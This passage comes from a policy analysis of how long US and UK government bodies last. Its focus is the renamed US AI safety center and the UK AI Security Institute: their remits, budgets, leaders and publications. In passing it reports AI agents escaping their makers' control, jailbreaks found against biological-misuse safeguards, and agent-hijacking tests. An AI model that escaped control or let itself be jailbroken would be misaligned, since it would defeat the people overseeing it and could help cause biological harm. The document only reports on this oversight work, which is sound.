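The other reading is that statutes and appropriations protected most of the targets. At least four of the eight are still open as separate bodies, Congress refused nearly every elimination request, and the administration gave up its main legal fights over the library institute and AmeriCorps. Wake Up To Politics goes further, arguing that only the closures Congress supported succeeded, since the Rescissions Act withdrew money from both USAID and the Corporation for Public Broadcasting.

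That is convincing for the corporation but less so for USAID. The administration had ended most of the agency's programs by March 2025, four months before Congress passed the act, so the vote cannot have caused the closure, though it may have made it harder to reverse. Lawsuits have not reversed it. In a suit over the cancelled grants and contracts, a federal judge has dismissed three claims and let another 15 go forward, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Can't Dodge Claims Over Slashed Foreign Aid*.

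The outcomes probably depended more on who benefited from each body. The library institute supports libraries in every state, and AmeriCorps places volunteers in local organisations across the country, so state governments had good reason to sue and members of Congress heard from their voters. Most of the people who depended on USAID lived abroad and could not vote in American elections. This fits the earlier finding that programs with many recipients in many congressional districts last longer. Timing may have mattered too, because the freeze on foreign aid came weeks before the orders against the smaller agencies, so opponents had less time to prepare.

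On this evidence, a statute protected an agency's legal existence very well, its budget fairly well and its staff badly. Lewis's rough forecast of one or two terminations was also about right, but only because courts and Congress spared most of the bodies the president had singled out.

It is too early for a proper survival study because less than two years have passed and we don't yet know how long the bodies still open will last. The dismantled ones may also come back. Brookings points out that a later administration could reverse many of the changes at the Education Department because Congress has not written them into law, though moving the programs back would also have drawbacks.

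Reviving USAID would be harder, even with its statute intact. Mike Benz, who helped the administration investigate the agency, told Head that people will be less willing to build careers there now that they know a president might shut it down again.

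## What happened to the US and UK AI safety institutes?

The Trump administration kept the US AI Safety Institute, a very small agency that no law protected, while it was dismantling agencies that Congress had written into law. The institute tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The government has renamed it twice since 2025. Its British counterpart also has a new name, and it has more staff and money. Neither has closed, but readers can tell little about what an organisation does from its name, so this section looks separately at their remits, staff, budgets and published work.

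### The founding of the institutes

Both institutes date from the first week of November 2023, when the British government held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The UK institute grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had set up in spring 2023 with £100 million. The US institute was a new unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency best known for its work on measurement.

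Executive action created both institutes. The Commerce Department announced the US institute two days after President Biden signed a broad order on AI. Donald Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, but the institute stayed open because the department had set it up on its own authority. Members of Congress have introduced bills to establish it in law.

Both institutes began with broad remits. The US institute covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. The UK institute planned to study the dangerous abilities of AI models, their effects on society (including bias and misinformation), the security of AI systems and the risk of losing control of them.

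Biden set narrower priorities for the US institute in a national security memorandum in October 2024. He made it the government's main contact for companies willing to have their models tested, and asked it to lead unclassified tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological threats, chemical weapons, and AI systems that act on their own. He assigned nuclear risks to the Department of Energy.

The US institute started with about $10 million and signed agreements with the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a wiki article with a machine-written summary. That November, the US and UK institutes published a joint test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biology, cyberattacks, software development and the model's safeguards. Their joint test of OpenAI's o1, published in December, also covered biology. In January 2025,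 NIST released draft guidance on how companies should manage misuse risks, with an appendix on chemical and biological misuse.

### From "safety" to "standards and innovation"

The new administration took more than four months to decide what to do with the US institute. It left the institute out of an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. By late May it planned to rename the institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. According to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), an early draft of the announcement gave the renamed body largely the same responsibilities as before.

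On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would be renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In a Commerce Department statement, he complained that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security".

He did not object to testing, though. At an awards ceremony a week earlier, he had spoken of the need for a place to find out whether anyone had checked a model and whether it was safe. He added, "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. This promise did not reduce the institute's powers, because it had never been able to regulate anyone.

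The table compares the remit under each of the three names. The last column comes from the center's current official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

| | AI Safety Institute, 2023–24 | CAISI, June 2025 | CAISSI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Advance the science and practice of AI safety | Help industry test and secure commercial AI | The same, with "SI" for "AI" |
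| Risks named | Cyberattacks, biology, chemical weapons, AI acting on its own; also public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable" risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons | The same |
| Role with companies | Main government contact for voluntary testing | The same | The same |
| Work on foreign AI | Cooperate with allied institutes on testing | Compare American and rival systems, look for backdoors, oppose burdensome foreign regulation | The same |

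The part of the remit about biology hardly changed. Lutnick's three examples of national security risks are all in Biden's memorandum, and so is the institute's role as the main contact for companies. Comparing the 2025 remit only with the institute's original one overstates the change, because Biden had already turned the institute towards national security eight months earlier.

The center's duties still changed. References to individual rights and public safety disappeared, and the word "safety" does not appear in the list. The center must also now promote American interests, including "U.S. dominance" of international standards, which gives it less reason to publish bad news about American models.

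Lutnick's list omits Biden's fourth risk, AI systems that act on their own. But the list only gives examples, so the center could still work on that risk. In October 2026, after AI agents had escaped their makers' control, the center helped write guidance on preventing and responding to such incidents.

### Leaders, money and publications in 2026

In April 2026 the government hired a director for the center and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months. The center has had no permanent director since, and the head of NIST is also its acting director. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News, is the source for these details. It describes the center as tiny and reports that other staff have left too.

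The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. It reportedly started with the same amount, so inflation has reduced what it can buy, while the models it has to test have become far more capable.

In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly ordered the center to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models can do (Hsiao, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, 2026). Later that month Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials asking them to let the center publish again (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He praised the center for exposing security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In August members of Congress also started asking why the reports had stopped.

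NIST (2026) released CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page study of a Chinese model, on 17 July, after the reported order. The Associated Press therefore overstated the change when it reported in November that the center had "stopped publishing its research". In the study, dated 8 July, the center judged the model, which is *open-weight* (anyone can download and run it), similar in overall ability to an American model released six months earlier.

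The order may have covered only American models, or officials may have relaxed it after Budd's letter. The center has also kept publishing guidance. Congress and the public seem to have lost mainly the center's findings about leading American models, which matter most for judging what AI can now do.

A center ordered to stop publishing can still test models. There are reasons to keep some results secret, especially in biology, where a detailed account of what a model got right could help someone plan an attack. But outsiders can't distinguish a center that tests models in secret from one that has nearly stopped testing them, so a researcher who judged the center by its public output could easily be wrong about whether its work had declined.

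The center also has new competition within the government. On 2 June 2026 Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to create classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. In his letter, Budd asks the administration to let the center work alongside the NSA. He says the order does not cover biology, so it does not affect the center's biological work. But if cyber testing shifts to the other agencies, the center will lose one of its main subjects.

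Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics worry that political appointees will soften its findings to please the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money.

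The center is independent only by custom, although the Associated Press calls it an "independent division" of the Commerce Department. Congress has not given its director a fixed term or protected the center in any of the other ways that Lewis studied, so the president can change whom it reports to without a new law.

### The second American renaming

The center's second new name came from an unrelated campaign to replace the term "AI". Trump had complained about the word "artificial" since 2025, and in September 2026 he told the United Nations that American documents would now use "Super Intelligence". *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces how the idea developed. On 29 September, Trump ordered the whole executive branch to use the new term instead of "AI" (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*,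 2026).

NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page first posted nine years earlier, had its new title by the next day. The center's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), was in official use by 16 October, the date of NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which gives guidance on AI agents that exceed their instructions. The center was therefore renamed in late September or the first half of October.

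The center's remit on the current page is almost word for word the same as in June 2025. Apart from the new term, the only notable difference is that two mentions of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory are gone, and the page refers to NIST staff in general instead. The government's plans for the center can't be inferred from the renaming, because every other American body with "AI" in its name was under the same order.

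### The UK institute

Labour won the British general election in July 2024, eight months after the Conservatives launched the institute. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also announced a new team on criminal misuse, to be run jointly with the Home Office.

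Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation that studies the social effects of AI, objected that the government had deliberately cut bias from the remit. Both were partly right, because bias had been in the original plan but the safety institute had published little about it. Its main early results, from May 2024, covered chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, agents and safeguards. Several models answered more than 600 expert-written questions on chemistry and biology about as well as people with PhD-level training.

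The institute also kept much of its wider work after the name change, so its remit narrowed less than Kyle's announcement suggested. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, has sections on biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and AI's effects on society.

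By 2025 the UK institute had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, consistent with the Associated Press's figure of around $80 million. On 24 October 2026 the Treasury published *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, which included new money for the institute and a biosecurity lab.

The institute's leadership changes look more orderly than the American ones. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. She stayed on as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

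On 29 November 2026 the institute's two directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham to warn about the speed of AI development (de Zoete and Burnikell 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The directors believe, though with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to "oversee and control them". They also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof these methods will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times 2026, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

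Burnham used the letter to launch four principles for international talks, one of which is that independent experts, perhaps working inside AI companies, should check whether developers are managing the risks. He also praised Sunak for founding the institute and called it "a global asset". Politicians rarely credit an opponent with creating a public body, and a minister who has done so in front of a committee would find it awkward to close it soon afterwards.

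The two institutes are now in very different positions. The British directors' letter gave the prime minister a worrying assessment, and the government published it within a day. The American center has no permanent director and may not be free to publish its findings on the leading American models.

### How much of the work is on biological risk?

Neither institute seems to publish a breakdown of its spending by type of risk, so any figure for biology is an estimate. Biosecurity is one of three risks named in the US center's remit, and evaluating those risks is one of its six duties. A third of the center's money would be about $3.3 million a year, but it probably spends less than that on biology, since it also writes general guidance and compares American and Chinese models.

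If the UK institute spent a third of its budget on chemistry and biology, that would be about $27 million. The true share is probably lower, because chemistry and biology together are one of several research areas. But even a tenth of the budget would be $8 million, nearly as much as the American center's entire budget.

The UK institute's published work on biology is also more substantial. Its 2025 trends report found that people without training were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recovering a virus in the laboratory with an AI model as with only the internet. The institute also tests safeguards by looking for *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to answer questions it should refuse. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a general jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later.

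These tests mostly measure what people can plan or find out on a computer. A plan that experts judge workable can still fail in the lab, where a beginner has to handle cells and notice when something has gone wrong. If the new biosecurity lab runs physical experiments, it could help measure the gap between planning the work and doing it.

The US center seems to do more on chemistry now. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, which it developed in partnership with the center. DualChem is a set of 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose the subject. Scale tested about 30 models on the questions. The models were right about half the time, and the best scored about 67 percent.

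More worryingly, the models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous. Scale's researchers expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

In November the center released a draft on measuring *uplift*, the help an AI model gives someone beyond what that person could already do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until 22 February 2027. The method is useful for many kinds of risk, but researchers have relied on it most in biology, because they want to know whether a model could give a novice an expert's skills.

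### A new label or a new purpose?

When Lutnick announced the first American renaming, some supporters of AI oversight were relieved. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an article for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie described the change as the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Such groups had wanted the institute to survive, so they had a reason to describe the change as small, while Lutnick had a reason to exaggerate the break with Biden.

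The center's publications are better evidence than either description. The table lists some of the main ones.

| Date | Publication | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the UK | Biology, cyberattacks, software, safeguards |
| December 2024 | Test of OpenAI's o1, with the UK | Biology, cyberattacks, software |
| January 2025 | Draft guidance on misuse | Managing risk, with an appendix on chemistry and biology |
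| **June 2025** | **Renamed CAISI** | |
| Early 2026 | Draft guidance on automated tests | Making test results reliable |
| Spring 2026 | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | A Chinese model's abilities |
| July 2026 | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | A Chinese model's general and cyber abilities, and its safeguards |
| **Autumn 2026** | **Renamed CAISSI** | |
| October 2026 | Guidance on incidents, with the NSA and CISA | AI agents that exceed their instructions |
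| October 2026 | DualChem, with Scale AI | Chemistry |
| November 2026 | Draft guidance on uplift | Measuring the help a model gives |

The center has clearly kept similar methods and continued some of its projects. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* could easily have appeared under Biden. The partnership with Scale began in February 2025, when the center was still the AI Safety Institute, and produced its first results under the center's third name. The center has also continued to work with the UK institute, and NIST lists a joint project carried out after both had changed their names.

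Public work on biology, however, seems to have shrunk after the first renaming. Biology was a main subject of both joint tests in 2024, but the headline findings on GLM-5.2 are about other things. The center may be testing biological risk without publishing the results. It was still working with the companies in September 2025, according to accounts they published that month. In OpenAI's account, the American center looked for ways to hijack an AI agent, while the UK institute tried to get around the safeguards against biological misuse. This suggests that the UK took on more of the biology work, though one company's account is weak evidence of a general pattern.

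The models being tested also changed, from new American ones in 2024 to Chinese ones in the later evaluations in the table. This matches the 2025 remit, which put much more weight on competition with other countries. The center's reports on Chinese models still compare them with American ones, but Congress can't learn from a comparison of general ability whether an American company's newest model could help a terrorist.

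The first American renaming therefore came with a real but partial change of purpose, while the second changed only the name. The most serious changes happened between the two, so anyone tracking only the center's name would have missed them. The reported limit on publishing came a year after the first renaming and about four months before the second, and the center lost two directors in the same period.

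The British renaming was milder. It removed bias from the institute's remit, added crime and kept biology. The institute has since published more on biology and received more money under a government of a different party from the one that founded it.

Most researchers who count closures would treat both institutes as still open. Greasley and Hanretty count a change of name as an ending, so by their rule the US institute has ended twice since 2025 and the UK institute once. That makes the UK institute, which is better funded, look only slightly more durable. Counting closures by any such rule would miss the difference that matters most for biological risk, which is that one government still regularly publishes its institute's findings and the other mostly does not.

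## How long should a body that oversees AI and biological risk be expected to last?

Neither AI institute would likely appear in the data researchers have used to count closures. Lewis left out offices too small for an entry in the government's handbook. Boin and colleagues followed 142 agencies that had each spent at least a year on the handbook's list of independent agencies, whereas the US center is part of NIST. The British studies cover executive agencies and bodies at some distance from ministers, but the UK institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Any estimate of how long the institutes will last is therefore based on closure rates for bodies that differ from them in size and legal form.

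The coding rules are easier to carry over.

| What counts as an ending | US center | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| The body and all its parts disappear (Kaufman, according to Glor) | Continues | Continues |
| Name, location and function all change (Lewis) | Continues: two new names and a partly new function, but the same location | Continues: a new name and a slightly different function |
| Abolition, merger, split or absorption (Boin and colleagues) | Continues | Continues |
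| It survives in no other form (Berry, Burden and Howell) | Continues, perhaps as a mutation | Continues |
| Any of several changes, including a new name (Greasley and Hanretty) | Ended twice | Ended once |

The US center is closer than the UK institute to counting as terminated under Lewis's rule, because it has a new name and arguably a new function. Only its place inside NIST clearly keeps it from meeting the rule's definition of termination.

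That could change without any hostility to the center. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of a Great American AI Act (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026)). According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the draft would move the center out of NIST, put it in charge of licensing the organisations that audit AI models, and authorise $100 million a year for it. If the center also changed its name, Lewis would have to record a termination, even though the center would have more power and about ten times its current appropriation.

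### Lewis's ratios applied to the US center

Three of Lewis's hazard ratios applied to the US institute when Donald Trump took office in January 2025. The Commerce Department had set it up by executive action, the new president came from a different party than its founder, and one party controlled the presidency and both chambers of Congress. Lewis's coefficient for creation by statute is −0.73, so having no statute adds 0.73. The other two coefficients are 0.52 and 0.67:

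exp(0.73 + 0.52 + 0.67) = exp(1.92) = 6.8

The institute's hazard of termination was therefore almost seven times that of a similar body with a statute, a friendly president and divided government. Lewis also gives a ratio for a change in the House majority, but it doesn't apply here because Republicans already held the House when the institute opened in November 2023, and Democrats did not win it back until November 2026 (CBS News, *Democrats retake House majority after 4 years*, 2026).

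If the errors in the three estimates are unrelated, Lewis's standard errors give a 95 percent range of about 4 to 12 around the 6.8. The second version of his model gives 5.2 for the same three circumstances.

It is also a ratio, not a probability. If the safer body had a 1.5 percent chance of closing each year, the institute's annual chance would be about 10 percent, and it would still have about four chances in five of lasting two years. Its survival through 2025 and 2026 is therefore no evidence that the ratios are wrong.

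The ratio changes in January 2027 because Democrats won at least 54 Senate seats and about 255 House seats in the midterm elections (Mesa 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). The end of unified government lowers it from 6.8 to 3.5. Lewis's coding would then raise it to 4.5, because the House majority will belong to a different party than it did in November 2023. That increase is backwards, since the incoming majority is the party of the president who founded the institute. Lewis compares each branch only with its own past, which works badly for a body that one party's president created while the other party held the House.

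There are better reasons to treat the example as an illustration. Lewis uses party as a proxy for hostility, but party is a poor proxy in this case. The administration asked Congress for $27 million for the center in fiscal year 2027, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants the center to grow. Congress had provided up to $10 million the year before, and presidents rarely ask to more than double the funding of something they plan to close.

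Other omitted factors, however, suggest a higher risk of termination. Among the 142 independent agencies, those with the smallest budgets were 3.2 times as likely to end as the others, and the risk was highest between the ages of three and nine. Both institutes turned three in November 2026. These ratios can't simply be multiplied by Lewis's, because they come from different models and different agencies.

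### A rough range for both institutes

The overall closure rates are a better basis for a forecast. The agencies in Lewis's study ended at a rate of 3.8 percent a year, British executive bodies at about 5 percent, and British executive agencies at about 6 percent. If the institutes resemble these bodies, each has a half-life of 12 to 18 years and a 55 to 68 percent chance of lasting another ten years. The US center is probably towards the lower end of those ranges, because it is smaller and no statute protects it.

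A change of party seems to be less of a threat in Britain. Greasley and Hanretty found that it made no difference to the bodies they studied. O'Leary (2015) also found no significant effect of political turnover on which bodies the coalition government marked for abolition or merger in October 2010. Advisory bodies were five times as likely as other types to be marked. That is mildly reassuring for the UK institute, which has a large technical staff and runs its own tests. The institute has also survived one change of governing party. A new minister who wants to make a mark is a more likely danger, as James and colleagues found for executive agencies.

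### Four other bodies and programs

Four American bodies and programs with duties in biological or chemical security offer a closer comparison, though four cases are too few to estimate a termination rate.

| Body or program | Legal basis | Last clear position |
|---|---|---|
| White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy | Statute, 2022 | In law, but practically empty by mid-2025 |
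| Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, Department of Homeland Security | Departmental decision, 2017; statute with a five-year limit, 2018 | Living on short extensions from late 2023; the administration proposed breaking it up in 2025 |
| National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity | Health department charter, 2004; statute, 2022 | In law, but dependent on officials to appoint members and ask for advice |
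| Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, Department of Homeland Security | Temporary statutes from 2006 | Authority expired in July 2023; Congress had not restored it by mid-2025 |

Congress or the administration may have changed any of these positions by late 2026.

In 2018 the first Trump administration folded the National Security Council's pandemic team into other teams. It didn't need Congress's approval because no law protected the team. Covid arrived less than two years later. At the end of 2022 Congress passed a law creating a White House pandemic office, which opened the following summer. The second Trump administration left that law in place but let the office empty out. Under Lewis's rule, at most the 2018 change would count as a termination, but the White House had few pandemic staff after either change.

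The chemical program shows how a program can end without anyone deciding to end it. The Department of Homeland Security used it to make about 3,200 high-risk sites, such as chemical plants, guard against theft and attack. Every law behind the program had an expiry date, and Congress had always extended it. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to do so again, but Senator Rand Paul objected to a quick vote in the Senate and the program's authority expired. Inspectors could no longer enforce its rules, although their agency, CISA, continued its other work. The lapse would therefore appear in a count of terminated programs but not in a count of terminated agencies.

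The weapons of mass destruction office also began with a departmental decision and then gained a statute with a time limit. Its programs include BioWatch, a network of air samplers meant to detect a biological attack on a city. The office's troubles could affect the AI center directly, because the Institute for Progress expects the center to develop its chemical and biological tests with departments that have the right expertise, such as Homeland Security and Energy. If the office's experts scatter, the center will have a harder time finding partners.

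The biosecurity board advises the government on research that could be misused, such as experiments that make viruses more transmissible. Lewis would have excluded it because it is an advisory body. A board like this costs very little, so abolishing it would save little money, but officials can easily make it irrelevant by not consulting it.

All four were in trouble even though Congress had not voted to abolish any of them, as was true of most of the agencies that Trump targeted in 2025.

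### Would a statute protect the US center?

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), also sponsored by Obernolte, would establish the center in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name. The director would have to set up a process for companies to voluntarily submit their models for tests of national security risks, including biological and chemical ones. The center would gain no regulatory power. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032 and expire five years after enactment.

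The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. Obernolte proposed raising the authorised amount to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure. Transformer instead reports that Obernolte withdrew the amendment because the Appropriations Committee had set a ceiling of $20 million.

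Supporters have little time left, because any bill that has not become law expires when the new Congress meets in January 2027. The larger Great American AI Act was still a draft in July. By then it had almost no chance of passing in this Congress, because its provision overriding state AI laws was too broad for most Democrats.

Codifying the center has support in both parties. At a hearing earlier in 2026, Obernolte argued that it would be "unhealthy" for every administration to start a new agency, according to MeriTalk. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that the center should be written into law, but he wanted it to focus on technical standards. Democrats supported the bill in committee, so their victory in November does not obviously hurt its prospects. Disagreement is more likely over what the center should do and how much it should cost.

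If Lewis's ratio applies to the center, a permanent statute would roughly halve its risk of termination. But the bill has an expiry date, and Lewis found that temporary agencies had 3.7 times the hazard of others. Multiplying that by 0.48 for the statute gives about 1.8, which, taken literally, means the bill would make the center less secure than it is now. The data on 142 independent agencies suggest the opposite. A body set up by a department ranks three steps below one created by Congress, which implies about 4.1 times the hazard (1.6 × 1.6 × 1.6). A sunset clause multiplies the hazard by only 2.7, so the bill would cut the center's risk by about a third.

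Lewis's figure is probably the worse guide. Lewis defined temporary agencies as those with a limited job to finish, such as the Resolution Trust Corporation, which sold off the assets of failed savings banks. Testing AI models has no obvious end point. And if the law expired, the Commerce Department could presumably keep the center going on its own authority, as it does now. Still, the chemical program shows that an expiry date can endanger a program even when hardly anyone in the House wants it to end. Removing the date would do more for the center's survival than most of the bill's other provisions.

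The bill would do less to prevent the center from being ignored or silenced. The director could publish the center's evaluations, but would need a company's consent to publish any that revealed information the company had supplied. The director would also have no fixed term, so a commerce secretary who disliked a report could presumably replace the director. But the president's staff would have to include the center whenever they brought agencies together to discuss AI policy. The secretary would also have to report to Congress every year on the center's budget, gaps in its staff and new AI capabilities that could affect national security, which would at least make it harder to weaken the center unnoticed.

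### Oversight that lasts too long, and oversight that fades

Some people worry that a body that oversees AI and biological risk will outlast those risks. The National Taxpayers Union's *Reform legislation would help sunset outdated federal programs* argues that programs persist because Congress has no regular way to review them. The group, which campaigns for lower taxes and spending, supports a 2025 bill that would require every federal agency to justify its existence periodically.

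The worry is reasonable in principle. AI tests for biological risk could become much less useful if, for example, companies that sell synthetic DNA reliably refused dangerous orders, or if new vaccines arrived fast enough to contain an attack. The testers would know best whether the risk had fallen, but their jobs would depend on the answer.

Keeping a small testing center too long, however, costs little. The earlier test compares a body's yearly cost with the expected cost of rebuilding it. By that test, a center that costs $27 million a year and has a 5 percent yearly chance of being needed is worth keeping if rebuilding it would cost more than $540 million. The rebuilding cost includes the harm done in the meantime, and even a modest epidemic can cost far more than that.

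The concern is stronger for a licensing system like the one in the Great American AI Act. Companies would pay for the audits, so the center's budget would no longer reflect the system's full cost. The licensed auditors would also have a strong reason to defend the requirement, because they would earn their income from it. If Congress creates such a system, it should decide in advance what evidence would justify ending it.

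There is currently more evidence for the opposite concern, that oversight will fade while the risk remains. In July 2026 Transformer judged that the US center was not under threat but had been "sidelined". That June, the Commerce Department had used export controls to block two of Anthropic's models. The center had apparently tested at least one of them days earlier, but its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision. In the safety documents for several of their 2026 models, OpenAI and Anthropic list vulnerabilities found by the UK institute but none found by the US center.

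Money is part of the problem. The Institute for Progress estimates that the center would need $26 million a year to operate at a minimal level and $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it. In fiscal year 2026 it had about $15 million, a third of which came from a temporary loan that ended that year. The institute supports a larger center, but the president requested $1 million more than its lower estimate.

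It would still be an exaggeration to call the center hollowed out. Two people familiar with it told Transformer that it was continuing to test leading models, and its technical staff have a strong reputation. OpenAI, whose models the center tests, has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, according to ABC News. That backing could help the center survive, but it could also make it reluctant to upset the companies, which take part voluntarily and can stop.

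A periodic review could address both concerns if the center continued by default. Opponents would have to show that the risk had fallen in order to close it, whereas an automatic expiry date would require supporters to win a vote every few years to keep it open. A center can keep its legal status after it has stopped doing any work, so the reviewers could ask how many models it tested before release, how many of its experts work on biology, and whether anyone changed a decision because of its results.

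### How long rules last

The closure rates describe organisations, so they can't show how long a restriction on AI or biological research would last. Rules often outlive the body that wrote them. The Civil Aeronautics Board closed long ago, but the Department of Transportation still enforces a rule, begun by the board, that makes airlines compensate many passengers bumped from overbooked flights. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, it kept the commission's rules and orders in force until someone changed them.

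A rule can also end while the body carries on. In his 2023 order on AI, President Biden told the Commerce Department to make companies report on their most powerful models. The requirement ended when Trump revoked the order, but the AI Safety Institute stayed open. The chemical security program's regulations, by contrast, remained in the federal rulebook after July 2023, but nobody could enforce them.

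A simple calculation shows how far apart the two lifespans can be. Suppose governments repeal a rule at a rate r each year, the body that enforces it closes at a rate h, and another body takes over enforcement in a share q of those closures. The rule then stops working at a yearly rate of:

r + h × (1 − q)

If the body's termination rate h is Lewis's 3.8 percent a year, the repeal rate r is 1 percent, and another body takes over nine times out of ten, the rule stops working at a rate of about 1.4 percent a year. The rule then has a half-life of 50 years, compared with 18 for the body. The repeal rate and the share of takeovers are invented, but the share could be even higher, judging by the British executive agencies, where only 2 percent of endings eliminated the functions.

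Neither institute can impose binding restrictions. If the US center closed, companies could keep using its testing methods or drop them. Congress would have to pass any law restricting, for example, the release of models that can design dangerous viruses, and a different agency might enforce it. The law's expiry date and how often Congress repeals comparable laws would help show whether it is likely to become permanent. Jordan Ragusa's work on landmark laws is more relevant to that question than any count of agencies.
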